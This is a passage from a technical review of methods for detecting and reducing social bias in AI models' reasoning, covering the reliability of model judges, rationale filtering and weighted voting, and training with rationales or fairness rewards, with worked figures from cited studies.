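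In Zou and colleagues' remedy, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into one reference answer, and compares the originals with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, but roughly doubled the time per judgement in a test on another model. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o still picked the same answer only 45.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

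Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models as judges by damaging the input and checking whether the score fell. The judge first rates an answer from 1 to 10, given the question and the image. It then rates the same answer with a black image, an unrelated image or no question. The sensitivity score is the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

sensitivity = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

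If the score rises when a black image replaces the correct one, the sensitivity counts as 0. A judge that scores an answer 9 with the correct image and 7 with a black one has a sensitivity of 2/8, or 0.25. A good judge's sensitivity should be close to 1, since nobody can confirm an answer about an image without seeing it.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
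| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with reasoning | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all tests | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

When shown neither the image nor the question, GPT-5.1 would still give an average score of about 7.4 to an answer that had earned a 9. LLaVA-Critic-72B lowered its scores more in that test, but although it was trained specifically to judge, it lowered them less than GPT-5.1 did when the question was kept and the image was replaced with a black or unrelated one. The results for Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Opus-4.5 show that judges can avoid this weakness, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.

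To address the objection that the judges had to give a number even when the input made no sense, Lee and colleagues let three of them decline to answer. These judges declined in 7% to 26% of cases, and their overall results on the remaining cases were slightly worse than before. Instructing the judge to inspect the question, image and answer separately raised the average score across the benchmark's nine tests from 0.66 to 0.73 for a smaller Qwen3-VL model and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini.

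A judge that doesn't detect an unrelated photograph is unlikely to detect an invented detail. Suppose a VLM labels a man a criminal, and its rationale is that he is wearing a prison uniform. The judge can check this only against the picture. If the man is wearing one, the rationale is based on relevant evidence, but if he is wearing an ordinary orange jacket, the model may have relied on a stereotype.

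Judges can also be manipulated. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes how irrelevant labels or a more confident style can change a text-only judge's verdict and explanation.

### Is the judge independent?

A judge from the same family as the model it assesses may share that model's blind spots or prefer its style. Lee and colleagues compared the scores that judges gave to answers from three models and found that the judges tended to favour their own answers. They also cite research on text-only judges in which similarity to the assessed model affected the scores.

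In OpenAI's study, GPT-4o judged answers from GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model. Comparing GPT-4o's judgments with those of human raters is a partial safeguard, though a weaker one for race. *FairLens* does not name the language model behind its judge, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.2, which had a very low bias rate, was judged by a model from its own family.

Using a judge from another company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but different companies' models can share a bias. In the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, models from several developers, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, favoured women or Black candidates in text-only applications. A judge with the same tendency might consider it reasonable for a model to be lenient with one candidate and strict with another. The tests covered the kind of models used as judges, but did not measure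 how much their biases affect their verdicts on other models.

Researchers could measure that effect by changing only the group in a rationale, for example by replacing "she" with "he" in "she seems caring, so she is probably a nurse", and checking whether the bias score changes. Neither *FairLens* nor Narayanan and colleagues report such a test, and El Kady and colleagues used only one judge.

Shared errors also limit the value of adding a second judge. Suppose two judges each detect 80% of 1,000 biased rationales. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40. If they make the same errors, both miss the same 200, and the second judge catches nothing that the first missed. High agreement between judges can therefore result from shared errors, so it doesn't show that they are reliable.

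### When bias is rare

Even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms if bias is rare. Suppose that 0.72% of a model's answers are biased. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of biased answers, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of unbiased ones. For 10,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 65 | 496 | 561 |
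| Not flagged | 7 | 9,432 | 9,439 |
| Total | 72 | 9,928 | 10,000 |

Only 65 of the 561 flags (about 12%) are correct. A developer who deleted every flagged answer would lose almost eight good answers for each biased one removed. If 20% of the answers were biased, 82% of the same judge's flags would be correct, so a judge that does well on a test full of stereotypes can still do poorly in ordinary use.

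The share of flags that are correct depends most on specificity. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase this share only to about 13%, while raising specificity to 99.5% would increase it to 57%. Some judges may already come close to that specificity on some models. The judge in *FairLens* flagged only 1.8% of GPT-5.2's answers, so false alarms made up at most 1.8% of those answers. But it flagged 21.9% of CogVLM's answers, so the flag rate alone can't rule out many false alarms there.

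False alarms also distort comparisons of bias before and after debiasing. In the example, the judge flags 5.6% of answers as biased, nearly eight times the true rate. If debiasing halved the true rate to 0.36%, the flagged share would fall only to 5.3%. If bias stayed the same but the model wrote more blandly, so that the judge wrongly flagged 4% of unbiased answers rather than 5%, the flagged share would fall to 4.6%, a drop more than three times as large.

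A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0561 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 0.72%. But the correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the developer estimated the specificity at 94.5% when it was really 95%, the formula would give only 0.13%.

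People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it did not flag. Reviewing only flagged answers shows how many flags are correct, but not which biased answers the judge misses. In the example, only about one in 1,300 unflagged answers is biased, so a random check of 500 of them would most likely find none. To estimate sensitivity without reviewing far more answers, reviewers would need a separate set with many known cases of bias, and those cases would have to resemble the ones the model produces.

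## Using a judge to filter or weight rationales

When a judge finds bias in a rationale, a developer can delete the biased steps, discard the whole rationale or give it less weight in a vote, any of which could change the model's decision. The experiments that directly test whether screening written reasoning can improve decisions used text-only models, so they don't show how well it would work when the evidence is a photograph.

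### Deleting biased steps

Wu and colleagues gave BBQ questions to two DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They then asked another model the same questions, giving it this reasoning to read. That model read all the reasoning in one run and, in the other, only the steps that GPT-4o had scored 0 for bias on a scale of 0 to 4.

| Second model | Original answers, without shared reasoning | Accuracy with all steps | Accuracy with biased steps deleted |
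|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek wrong, Llama right | 5.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek wrong, Qwen right | 16.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both wrong | 2.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both wrong | 1.7% | 54.3% |

Accuracy rose in all four comparisons, but the choice of questions may exaggerate the method's benefit. The DeepSeek model had answered every question wrongly, so deleting almost any part of its reasoning might have helped. Wu and colleagues did not compare the method with deleting random steps. They also did not test it on reasoning that had led to correct answers, where a deletion could remove a step the model needs.

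In the first two rows, the second model had answered every question correctly before it saw any of DeepSeek's reasoning, and even the screened reasoning made it less accurate.

Another problem is that the judge's prompt included the correct answer, so GPT-4o could have scored steps as biased because they led towards the wrong answer. A developer screening real decisions also doesn't have the correct answers to give the judge. Because of the cost, Wu and colleagues did not check GPT-4o's scores against human labels.

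The deletion rule is also very strict, since it deletes steps with a score of 1, including those that acknowledge a stereotype without reinforcing it. In some correct responses, the model mentioned a stereotype, rejected it and returned to the facts. Deleting such steps would remove the model's own correction.

Another option is to rewrite biased reasoning. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) tests this on models that write code. A lightweight detector finds biased reasoning, and the system rewrites it before the model writes the code. This reduced bias in the code by 84% on average and largely preserved its quality.

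### Tracking answers instead of wording

The published version of *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (Wu, Nian and colleagues, 2025) adds a method called Answer Distribution as Bias Proxy (ADBP), which doesn't need a bias judge. ADBP tracks how the model's answer changes as it reads more of its own reasoning. The model then compares its last answer with the most common alternative, along with the reasoning behind each, and chooses between them.

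If the model answered "unknown" after each of the first four steps and "the grandfather" after the last two, it would have to choose between those two answers, which gives it a chance to return to the earlier one. Wu and colleagues report that ADBP did better than deleting biased steps in most cases.

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* compares ADBP with plain voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. It also proposes and tests self-review, in which the model checks its reasoning for stereotypes used as the main justification and for invented or irrelevant details, then answers again.

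The table shows results on BBQ. Bias is the difference between the numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, as a percentage of all ambiguous questions.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 7B: ambiguous accuracy / bias | DeepSeek-R1 7B: disambiguated accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 8B: ambiguous accuracy / bias | DeepSeek-R1 8B: disambiguated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 84.3% / 6.6 | 86.2% | 78.9% / 7.9 | 90.5% |
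| Plain voting | 88.4% / 5.1 | 86.9% | 83.4% / 6.0 | 90.0% |
| ADBP | 86.3% / 5.5 | 85.2% | 82.5% / 6.5 | 90.5% |
| Self-review | 91.0% / 3.3 | 84.3% | 87.0% / 4.0 | 89.1% |

ADBP did better than a single response on ambiguous questions, but plain voting, which includes no check for bias, did slightly better than ADBP. Any method that samples many rationales should therefore be compared with plain voting.

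Self-review did better than voting on ambiguous questions, so looking for specific faults seems to help even when a model judges itself. But accuracy under self-review fell by one to two points when the text made the answer clear. The model may have become too ready to answer "unknown", although the accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

### The Fairness Reward Model

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, keep every rationale but give the biased ones less influence. They call each rationale, with its answer, a reasoning chain. The method has five steps:

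1. Four Llama models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, write reasoning chains for 4,395 BBQ questions. The chains contain 255,000 steps in total.
2. GPT-4o-mini labels each step as biased or unbiased. It labelled 53,500 steps, or 21%, as biased.
3. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learns to predict these labels. This is the Fairness Reward Model.
4. For each new decision, the main model writes 32 chains. The reward model gives every step a fairness score between 0 and 1, and a chain's score is the average over its steps.
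5. Software converts the chain scores into weights and adds up the weights behind each answer. The answer with the largest total wins.

The fifth step uses a softmax, a formula that turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If r_k is the score of chain k, its weight is

w_k = e^(r_k/τ) / Σ e^(r_j/τ)

The sum runs over all the chains. The temperature, τ, sets how strongly fairness affects the weights. At a high temperature, the weights are nearly equal and the method becomes an ordinary majority vote. At a very low temperature, the highest-scoring chain almost entirely determines the answer.

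Suppose one chain scores 0.9 and answers "no", while two chains score 0.4 and answer "yes":

| Temperature | e^(r/τ) for "no" | Total e^(r/τ) for "yes" | Share of the vote for "no" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 2 × 1.49 = 2.98 | 45% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 90.0 | 2 × 7.39 = 14.8 | 86% | No |

The result changes at a temperature of about 0.72. Hall and colleagues used 0.2 for Llama models but 0.01 for Mistral-7B. At 0.01, a chain that scores 0.05 more than another has 148 times its weight, so the highest-scoring chains mostly decide the vote.

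The labels behind the scores are only moderately reliable. Three of the researchers each labelled 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 75% of the time, while they agreed with one another 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and the researchers, compared with 0.61 among the researchers.

If the researchers, like GPT-4o-mini, had called 21% of steps biased, random labelling at those rates would already have produced 67% agreement.

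GPT-4o-mini sometimes labelled a step as biased only because it named a group, even when the step just repeated the question. It also missed implicit bias and bias in the form of invented details, such as a caregiving role based on a person's gender.

### Effects on decisions

The reward model first had to do well on BBQ questions outside its training data. It raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points over a majority vote, and on BBQ higher accuracy largely means less bias. Hall and colleagues then applied it, without further training, to three other kinds of decision:

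| Decision and dataset | Groups | Change in the gap between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | False-positive gap 25–75% smaller | Maintained |
| Whether to remove an online comment (Civil Comments) | Comments mentioning different religions or sexual orientations | Up to 40% smaller | About 4 points higher |
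| Which of four occupations fits a biography (Bias in Bios) | Men and women | More than 20% smaller | No significant loss |

These are changes in decisions, measured against recorded outcomes or labels, so they are stronger evidence than a lower bias score. In the COMPAS task, a smaller false-positive gap means the model wrongly labels Black and white defendants as high-risk at more similar rates.

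The remaining gaps can be large. For comments about religion, the equalized odds gap began at more than 60 percentage points and fell by more than 10. Hall and colleagues calculate this gap by adding the difference in true-positive rates to the difference in false-positive rates, so its maximum is 200 points. Even a 40% reduction would have left a gap of more than 36 points.

The improvement came from the weights, not from sampling more chains. An ordinary majority vote over the same 32 chains did not reliably narrow the gaps, and it widened the equalized odds gap for religion. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2, which also changes only the weights, narrowed the gaps on all three datasets.

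The quality of the scorer matters too. The same small Llama model did worse on both fairness and accuracy when it scored bias without any training. A version trained to score whole chains by whether their BBQ answers were correct increased the racial gaps on COMPAS. Telling the main model to be fair narrowed some gaps but substantially reduced accuracy.

Most of these experiments used Llama-3.2-3B to make the decisions. With Mistral-7B, whose reasoning was not in the training data, the gender gap in Bias in Bios fell by about a third. On COMPAS, accuracy rose by more than 10%, and the equalized odds gap was smaller than with a majority vote. However, the gap in true-positive rates was larger, so defendants who went on to reoffend were treated less equally than before.

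### What a chain's score misses

In one COMPAS example, two reasoning chains assess the same defendant. The first cites higher reoffending rates among Black people, predicts high risk, and scores 0.70. The second treats race as neutral, predicts low risk, and scores 0.93. At a temperature of 0.2, the second chain gets about 3.2 times the weight of the first.

The higher-scoring chain also has a factual error, since it calls the defendant a juvenile while the other chain gives an age of 21. The reward model, which rates how fair a step sounds and not whether it is true, scored that step 0.90.

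Averaging hides how much a biased step affects the prediction. In another example, two chains mention a link between race and reoffending. One sets the link aside and predicts low risk, while the other relies on it and predicts high risk. Their scores are 0.744 and 0.745, so they receive almost the same weight.

Long chains can dilute bias in the same way. The chain that scored 0.70 had step scores of 0.41, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.60. Adding four neutral steps that each scored 0.90 would raise the average to 0.80 without removing the racial argument.

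Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best on overt bias. COMPAS suits the method because the prompt states the defendant's race and a small model often cites race in its rationales. When rationales leave out the attribute that influenced the decision, as in the paired résumés, they may all receive similar scores, and the weighted vote then gives the same result as a majority vote. The model card for the reward model lists high-stakes decisions as outside its intended use.

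### BiasTrace: which reasoning precedes biased answers

Ramineni and colleagues asked which kinds of reasoning come before biased answers. They read several dozen rationales from two text-only models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with help from Claude Opus 4. The resulting scheme, BiasTrace, has six labels:

- Group assumption attributes a trait to a group without support in the text.
- Bias acknowledgement recognises that the reasoning might be biased.
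- Meta-reflection speculates about the purpose of the question, for example whether it is a trick.
- Outside demographic knowledge brings in studies or trends about a group.
- Outside topical knowledge brings in other facts about the subject.
- Overthinking means repeated self-doubt, or returning to the same options more than three times.

Ramineni and colleagues compared several judge models against the labels two people had given 100 rationales, and chose DeepSeek-V3.2. They dropped two further labels, for missing logic and unresolved reasoning, because the judge's kappa was below 0.2 for both.

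The judge then labelled the two Qwen models' rationales for 125,487 BBQ responses. Only 0.72% of the responses, or about 900, counted as biased, meaning both wrong and stereotyped. A regression estimated how each behaviour changes the odds of a biased answer, controlling for the model, the prompt, the type of question and the demographic category.

The table gives the judge's agreement with people and the odds ratios under the simpler of two prompts. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a biased answer are twice as high when the behaviour is present. The ratios for ambiguous questions combine each behaviour's main coefficient with its interaction term.

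| Behaviour | Kappa | Odds ratio, disambiguated questions | Odds ratio, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 0.64 | 7.6 | 17.7 |
| Outside demographic knowledge | 0.84 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Group assumption | 0.65 | 1.9 (not significant) | 9.2 |
| Outside topical knowledge | 0.30 | 0.8 (not significant) | 2.3 |
| Meta-reflection | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bias acknowledgement | 0.46 | Omitted | Omitted |

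Ramineni and colleagues omitted bias acknowledgement because including it made the estimates unstable.

Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer. Ramineni and colleagues also conclude that explicitly stereotyped language, which the group-assumption label captures, is not a significant predictor. But because the regression includes interactions, the non-significant coefficient applies only to disambiguated questions under the simpler prompt. Most biased answers occurred on ambiguous questions, where a group assumption raised the odds of a biased answer about ninefold. Checking rationales for stereotypes is therefore still useful, but a judge should not check only for them.

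The overthinking label partly reflects length, since rationales with it averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest. When Ramineni and colleagues added length to the regression, overthinking remained significant, but its main odds ratio fell from 7.6 to 2.5. Difficult questions might also cause both the hesitation and the biased answers, in which case making a model hesitate less would not necessarily make it fairer.

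A DeepSeek model showed a similar pattern in the test of self-review. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions fell sharply when its reasoning contained three or more words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", although the length of the reasoning alone only weakly predicted errors.

Biased answers are so rare that even strong warning signs are mostly false alarms. When overthinking occurred together with a group assumption or outside demographic knowledge, up to 30% of the answers were biased, more than 40 times the average rate.

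The signs also vary between models. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, did not overthink, and on its low-effort setting at least half of its responses had no written reasoning for a judge to read.

### Filtering before the vote

Ramineni and colleagues used these findings to write a new judge prompt. It describes five of the behaviours, leaving out bias acknowledgement, and the judge uses it to assess whether the reasoning is likely to lead to a biased conclusion. For each decision, a model writes eight chains and the judge, again DeepSeek-V3.2, removes those it flags. The final answer is chosen by a vote over the remaining chains, or over all eight if the judge flags them all.

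For example, suppose five chains answer "the grandfather" and three answer "unknown". "The grandfather" wins a plain vote. If the judge flags four of those five chains and none of the others, "unknown" wins by three votes to one.

The test used 1,100 BBQ questions, 100 from each demographic category. Each cell gives accuracy and the share of answers that were wrong and stereotyped:

| Model | One chain | Vote of all eight | Vote after filtering |
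|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5% / 3.6% | 90.0% / 2.5% | 90.7% / 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.5% / 4.3% | 90.0% / 4.0% | 91.2% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6% / 16.8% | 69.1% / 16.5% | 75.1% / 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.3% / 13.4% | 72.6% / 12.4% | 77.3% / 7.4% |

The middle column separates the effect of sampling from that of the judge. For Llama-3-8B, voting raised accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered bias by only 1.0. Filtering then raised accuracy by another 4.6 points and lowered bias by 5.0, so the judge provided most of the reduction in bias but less than half of the gain in accuracy.

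For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the judge contributed more to both. For Qwen3-1.7B, most of the improvement came from voting, and a comparison with a single chain would have greatly overstated the judge's contribution.

Out of 1,100 answers, Llama-3-8B gave 55 fewer biased answers and 51 more correct ones with filtering than with the plain vote, so filtering did not just replace stereotyped answers with other mistakes. But Ramineni and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for ambiguous and disambiguated questions, so some correct answers could have become "unknown" despite the overall gain.

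It is also unclear how much the judge relied on the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 is much larger than the four models it screened, and it was given the question and the answer options. It could have worked out the right answer itself and flagged chains that were leading to a different one. The filter would then be checking the weaker models' answers against a stronger model's, and using the stronger model's answer directly might be simpler and take less compute. A judge given only the final answers would have been a useful comparison.

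This explanation is less likely for Hall and colleagues' results because their reward model has 1 billion parameters, fewer than the models it screened. But neither method can help when every chain reaches the same biased answer.

### The COMPAS disagreement

Ramineni and colleagues also tested the Fairness Reward Model on COMPAS, where Hall and colleagues had reported fairer decisions. GPT-OSS-120B assessed 500 defendants, and four scorers rated its reasoning. Ramineni and colleagues then compared the ratings with each defendant's fairness contribution, which measures how much the prediction for that defendant affects the gap between Black and white defendants.

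| Scorer | Correlation with fairness contribution | Overlap, top 5% of defendants | Overlap, top 20% of defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasTrace prompt | 0.38 | 36% | 62% |
| Judge, scale of 0 to 5 | 0.32 | 55% | 49% |
| Judge, biased or unbiased | 0.30 | 27% | 57% |
| Fairness Reward Model | 0.01 | 9% | 17% |

The last column shows what share of the 20% of defendants with the largest contributions were also among the 20% whose reasoning the scorer rated most biased. Random scores would give an overlap of about 20%, so the reward model did no better than chance.

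This seems to contradict Hall and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. The fairness contribution depends on the prediction and not on the rationale:

contribution = ± prediction / number of defendants in the same group with the same outcome

Each prediction is 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk, and the sign of its contribution depends on the defendant's group. If the sample includes 150 Black defendants who did not reoffend, each one labelled high-risk contributes 1/150 in magnitude. A low-risk prediction contributes nothing even if its rationale is openly racist, while a correct high-risk prediction with a neutral rationale does contribute. A scorer could therefore do well on this test partly by giving worse ratings to rationales that end in "high risk".

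Hall and colleagues' method compares chains about the same person, so it also doesn't need scores that are comparable between defendants. Suppose one defendant's chains score 0.95 for low risk and 0.80 for high risk, while another's score 0.75 and 0.60. The weighting favours low risk for both, but comparing across defendants would make the second person's fairer chain (0.75) look worse than the first person's more biased one (0.80).

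Scores seem to vary with the details of the case. In one of Hall and colleagues' examples, a step about a drug charge scored only 0.75, although it did not mention race, age or sex. Such differences would weaken a correlation across 500 people but matter less when all 32 chains concern the same charge.

The models may matter as well. Hall and colleagues trained their reward model on Llama models and say that it needs reasoning in a specific step-by-step format. GPT-OSS-120B is much larger and reasons in a different style. The near-zero correlation could mean that the reward model doesn't transfer to such models, which would be a serious limitation because the successful tests all used small models.

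The result is therefore good evidence against using the reward model to pick out suspicious decisions by GPT-OSS-120B. It does not refute Hall and colleagues' finding of smaller gaps after weighted voting, because Ramineni and colleagues did not use either scorer to change the COMPAS predictions. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to screen the same set of chains for each defendant with both scorers, then compare the error rates for Black and white defendants.

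## Training on rationales and on judge scores

Screening rationales at the time of use leaves the model unchanged. A developer can instead put rationales or fairness scores into the training loss, so that the finished model needs no judge. Most experiments on this used text-only models.

### Fair-REF: an adversary combined with human rationales

The nearest thing to a combination of the two remedies is Fair-REF, which Talukdar and colleagues used to train the text-only model RoBERTa to label social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. The posts come from HateXplain, a dataset in which people also marked the words that justified each label and recorded which group the post targeted. Fair-REF trains three small networks on top of one shared encoder:

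- A task head predicts the label.
- A rationale head predicts which words people marked.
- An adversary predicts which of eight groups the post targets, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make it fail.

In the main version, the adversary has a weight of 0.5 and the rationale loss a weight of 0.2.

The "explanations" in this study are token attributions, numbers showing how much each word influenced the label. RoBERTa writes no rationale for a judge model to read. Talukdar and colleagues calculated the attributions with integrated gradients and SHAP. Integrated gradients tracks how the output responds to each word as the input changes gradually from blank to the full post. SHAP estimates the average effect of adding a word to different subsets of the other words.

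They then measured how well the attributions rank the marked words above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If people marked two words in a post, and those words have the highest and third-highest attributions, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The explanation-fairness gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. A gap of 0.03 could mean an average of 0.63 for posts about women and 0.60 for posts about refugees.

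The ablation shows what each part contributes:

| Training goals | Accuracy | Match with marked words (integrated gradients) | Explanation-fairness gap: integrated gradients / SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 / 0.049 |
| Label and rationales | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 / 0.043 |
| Label and adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 / 0.028 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 / 0.020 |

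The adversary produced most of the improvement in fairness, and the human rationales produced most of the improvement in matching people's explanations. Neither appears to have reduced accuracy, but the accuracy figures are unreliable. In the paper's main comparison, ordinary RoBERTa reached only 69.2%, which makes Fair-REF look seven points better instead of 1.5. RoBERTa trained for 10 passes through the data in that comparison and Fair-REF for 20, which may explain part of the difference.

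Talukdar and colleagues also varied the adversary's weight, and they give two sets of accuracy figures for the same settings:

| Adversary's weight | Gap (integrated gradients) | Accuracy, main text | Accuracy, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 or 0.061 | 75.6% | 78.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.024 | 75.8% | 76.8% |

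The gap shrinks steadily in both the main text's results and the appendix's. But raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 increases accuracy by 0.7 points in the main text and lowers it by 1.6 points in the appendix. Either change could be due to chance, because the test used only 1,924 posts and one random seed.

Moderation can also stay unfair when the explanation gap shrinks. The classifier could pick out the right words in every post and still be more likely to call a post hateful when it concerns one group. Error rates for each targeted group would show this, but Talukdar and colleagues report only overall accuracy and scores for each label. They do acknowledge that matching human rationales is different from faithfulness.

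Conversely, models can make equal decisions for unequal reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, studied models that make credit decisions from tables of financial data. They matched each applicant with the most similar person in the other group who had the same true outcome, then penalised differences between the pair's attributions. Models that already met outcome-fairness criteria still had substantial differences in attributions, and the penalty reduced these differences with a modest loss in performance.

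Such comparisons can mislead when each group has its own reference value, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the attribution for income is a person's income minus a reference value, in thousands of dollars. An applicant earning $60,000, compared with a group average of $50,000, gets 10. A similar applicant earning $62,000, compared with the other group's average of $55,000, gets 7, even though the model treats income identically for both. Using $50,000 as the reference for both gives 10 and 12, which reflects the real difference in income.

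No published experiment appears to train one VLM with both an attribute adversary and a judge's scores. Fair-REF's four-way ablation would be a good design for such an experiment, but Fair-REF tested a text classifier and took its rationale signal from words that people had marked.

### Training on correct reasoning

In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) fine-tuned three smaller text-only models on reasoning that a large reasoning model wrote while answering questions from SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension dataset. They kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers, and used neither an adversary nor any fairness signal. They then tested the models on BBQ, which was not in the training data.

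The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguous and disambiguated questions. "Answers only" means fine-tuning on SQuAD-v2 without the reasoning.

| Method | Age | Religion | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.8% / 77.8% | 12.5% / 66.5% | 15.3% / 68.8% |
| Prompt to think step by step | 12.9% / 81.2% | 8.2% / 73.7% | 9.6% / 71.8% |
| Answers only | 71.3% / 63.8% | 69.0% / 62.6% | 72.5% / 67.6% |
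| Reasoning and answers | 75.8% / 93.3% | 90.2% / 90.5% | 82.5% / 96.6% |

Most of the gain on ambiguous questions came from fine-tuning on answers alone, without reasoning. SQuAD-v2 includes questions the passage doesn't answer, and the prompts for both datasets included an instruction to reply "Not in background" in such cases. Fine-tuning on answers alone taught the model to abstain, but the model also abstained or erred more often when the text did contain the answer. Adding reasoning to the training data fixed that problem.

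Kabra and colleagues also trained Llama only on reasoning that had led to wrong answers. Its accuracy on the age questions fell to about 16%, whether or not the context was ambiguous. They conclude that flawed reasoning introduces harmful biases. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to give wrong answers to reading comprehension questions, since its errors were just as common when the text contained the answer.

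The main evidence about general ability here comes from the disambiguated questions, which test the same skill as the training data. Kabra and colleagues expect their method to help only with stereotyping that comes from misreading the context. Choosing between two plausible job candidates involves no misreading, so there is little reason to expect the method to help there.

The closest experiment on generative VLMs showed a clearer loss of maths accuracy. In *FairReason*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mixtures of bias questions and general reasoning problems. In the reinforcement-learning version, a fixed rule scored the model's responses, with no judge or adversary. As the share of bias questions rose from 0 to 20%, the score on VLBiasBench, a set of bias questions about images, rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.5% on geometry problems and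 from 53.2% to 47.0% on MathVerse, a set of visual maths problems. Training entirely on bias questions raised the VLBiasBench score by only another 0.01 and lowered accuracy to 56.0% on the geometry problems and 41.0% on MathVerse.

The training and test questions came from the same part of VLBiasBench, so the gain may not carry over to other decisions. The scores are also uncertain, because a chart in the paper shows the same model scoring 0.54 on VLBiasBench after reinforcement learning, well below any value in the table.

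### Putting fairness into the reward

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which learns to score answers from pairs in which people have marked the one they prefer. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a fairness constraint to the reward model's training. For each pair, the difference between the two rewards gives a probability that the reward model will favour the answer people preferred. The demographic-parity version of the constraint requires the average probability to be similar across groups. If the average were 0.75 for one group's pairs and 0.65 for another's, the gap of 0.10 would add a penalty to the loss, and the penalty's weight would grow as long as the gap exceeded the permitted limit.

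This constraint concerns how well the reward model predicts preferences for each group. It doesn't directly penalise a stereotyped answer. Choi and colleagues nevertheless found less stereotyping on BBQ when the reward model chose among the answer options. The table compares the original text-only models with the demographic-parity version, using a bias score scaled to run from −100 to 100:

| Model | Ambiguous accuracy, before / after | Ambiguous bias, before / after | Disambiguated accuracy, before / after |
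|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.9% / 63.2% | 14.7 / 6.8 | 83.2% / 83.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 42.1% / 46.6% | 11.9 / 9.2 | 71.9% / 72.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 59.0% / 59.2% | 11.4 / 9.1 | 74.1% / 75.1% |

Gemma's result is encouraging because its accuracy barely changed. Dividing the bias score by the error rate shows that about 70% of its wrong answers on ambiguous questions followed the stereotype before training, and about 59% did afterwards. Answering "unknown" more often could not by itself have caused this drop. For Phi-3-Mini, the share fell only from 60% to 59%, and most of the improvement came from more "unknown" answers.

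The comparison lacks an important control, a reward model trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so some of the improvement could come from preference training itself or from choosing answers by reward. Choi and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that a fairer reward leads to a fairer trained model. But their main tests use the reward only to pick an answer or rerank ten generated responses, so they provide little evidence about whether training a model on that reward makes it fairer in practice.

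In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a model on a learned bias score. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns choosing the most and least biased sentences in sets of four. The researchers trained a small RoBERTa model to predict scores based on these choices, then used its predictions as the reward for training Phi-2, a text-only model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2 improved on all the bias tests, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also rose.

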